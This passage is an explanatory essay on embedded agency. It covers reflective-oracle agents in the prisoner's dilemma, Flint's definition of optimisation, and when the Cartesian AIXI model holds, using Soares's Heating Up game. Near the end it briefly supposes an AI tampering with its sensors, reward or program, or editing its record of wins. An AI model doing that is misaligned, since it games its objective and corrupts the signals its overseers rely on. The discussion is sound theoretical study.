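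*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles for worlds that contain several agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes, which include the agent itself, its surroundings and any other agents. As in AIXI, shorter descriptions get more weight. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description of one agent also applies to the other. An agent's own action is therefore evidence about what similar agents will do.

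The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, each scores more by defecting, so standard game theory recommends defection. Now suppose a player thinks it 90 percent likely that the other will choose as it does. It expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points if it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 if it defects, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among their agents' hypotheses, the agents come close to playing the best response to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other players' choices are to their own.

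Many philosophers reject this way of choosing, because an action can be a sign of a good outcome without causing it. People carry umbrellas when rain is likely, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. Meulemans and colleagues defend the approach for agents that resemble each other. Their theory deals better with an agent meeting its copy than with the anvil problem. It also relies on the idealised computing power of reflective oracles, and its agents still have a fixed sequence of actions and percepts.

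### Optimisation without an agent

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) avoids drawing a boundary between agent and environment by describing them as one system. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, despite disturbances along the way. A building site fits this definition because if someone knocks down a half-finished wall, the builders put it up again, and the site still ends up with a house on it. A satellite in orbit does not, since a push moves it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

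The definition doesn't require separating the part that optimises from the part being optimised, such as builders from bricks, so it applies unchanged to embedded agents. It also covers a tree, where the two parts are hard to tell apart. Flint treats how easily they can be separated as a matter of degree.

As a result, the definition leaves out some of what people want from a theory of agency. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl meets it, though only weakly, and so do other things that merely come to rest. The definition doesn't include sensors or beliefs, so it can't distinguish a system that notices a disturbance from one that just rolls back. An observer still has to decide what belongs to the system, which configurations are targets and which disturbances count. Most importantly, the definition describes what a system tends to do, which doesn't help an agent choose between five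 dollars and ten. Choosing requires some account of options, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that considering putting a different agent into a situation already divides the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes.

### When the Cartesian model is good enough

That observation also supports the Cartesian model, since it is hard even to state a decision problem without the model. Demski and Garrabrant treat AIXI as an inspiration as well as a contrast, and say they would like to understand embedded agents the way they understand agents like AIXI. They compare studying AIXI to the work of a computer scientist who learns about runnable programs by studying one that nobody could run. Wyeth and Hutter defend the original design for a different reason. They found it so hard to prove anything about joint AIXI that they think Hutter was justified in keeping actions separate from percepts.

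The approximation fails in Soares's Heating Up game. An agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot, so the better choice depends on how much heat the agent gives off while thinking. In the Cartesian model, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so two agents that choose the same action must get the same prizes, even if one thought efficiently and the other overheated.

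A reader of Soares's forum post about the report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015) suggested giving the agent sensors that detect the heat of its own hardware, so that it could observe this physical fact about itself. This seems a good partial answer, because the agent could then learn that certain choices tend to go with overheating. But its thinking would still produce the heat, and the model doesn't treat thinking as an action, so the agent couldn't use the model to decide how long to think.

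The game suggests a condition for using the Cartesian model: the environment's response should depend on what the agent does, not on how it decided. Heat can break this condition, and so can a second agent that reads the first agent's source code or runs a copy of it. The agent must also be unable to gain by tampering with its sensors, its reward or its own program, and nothing else should be likely to damage them during the relevant period. Its hypotheses must also include one that is close enough to the truth. None of these conditions has to hold perfectly. A thermostat's heater slightly warms the circuit that controls it, and an engineer can safely ignore this unless the circuit gets hot enough to melt.

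An ordinary chess program meets these conditions almost completely, but it would meet them less well if it could buy computing time, read its opponent's code or edit the file that records its wins. Demski and Garrabrant accept that dualism is an approximation and expect it to break down more often as AI systems become more capable, since they will have more ways to affect things that are out of reach in the model.
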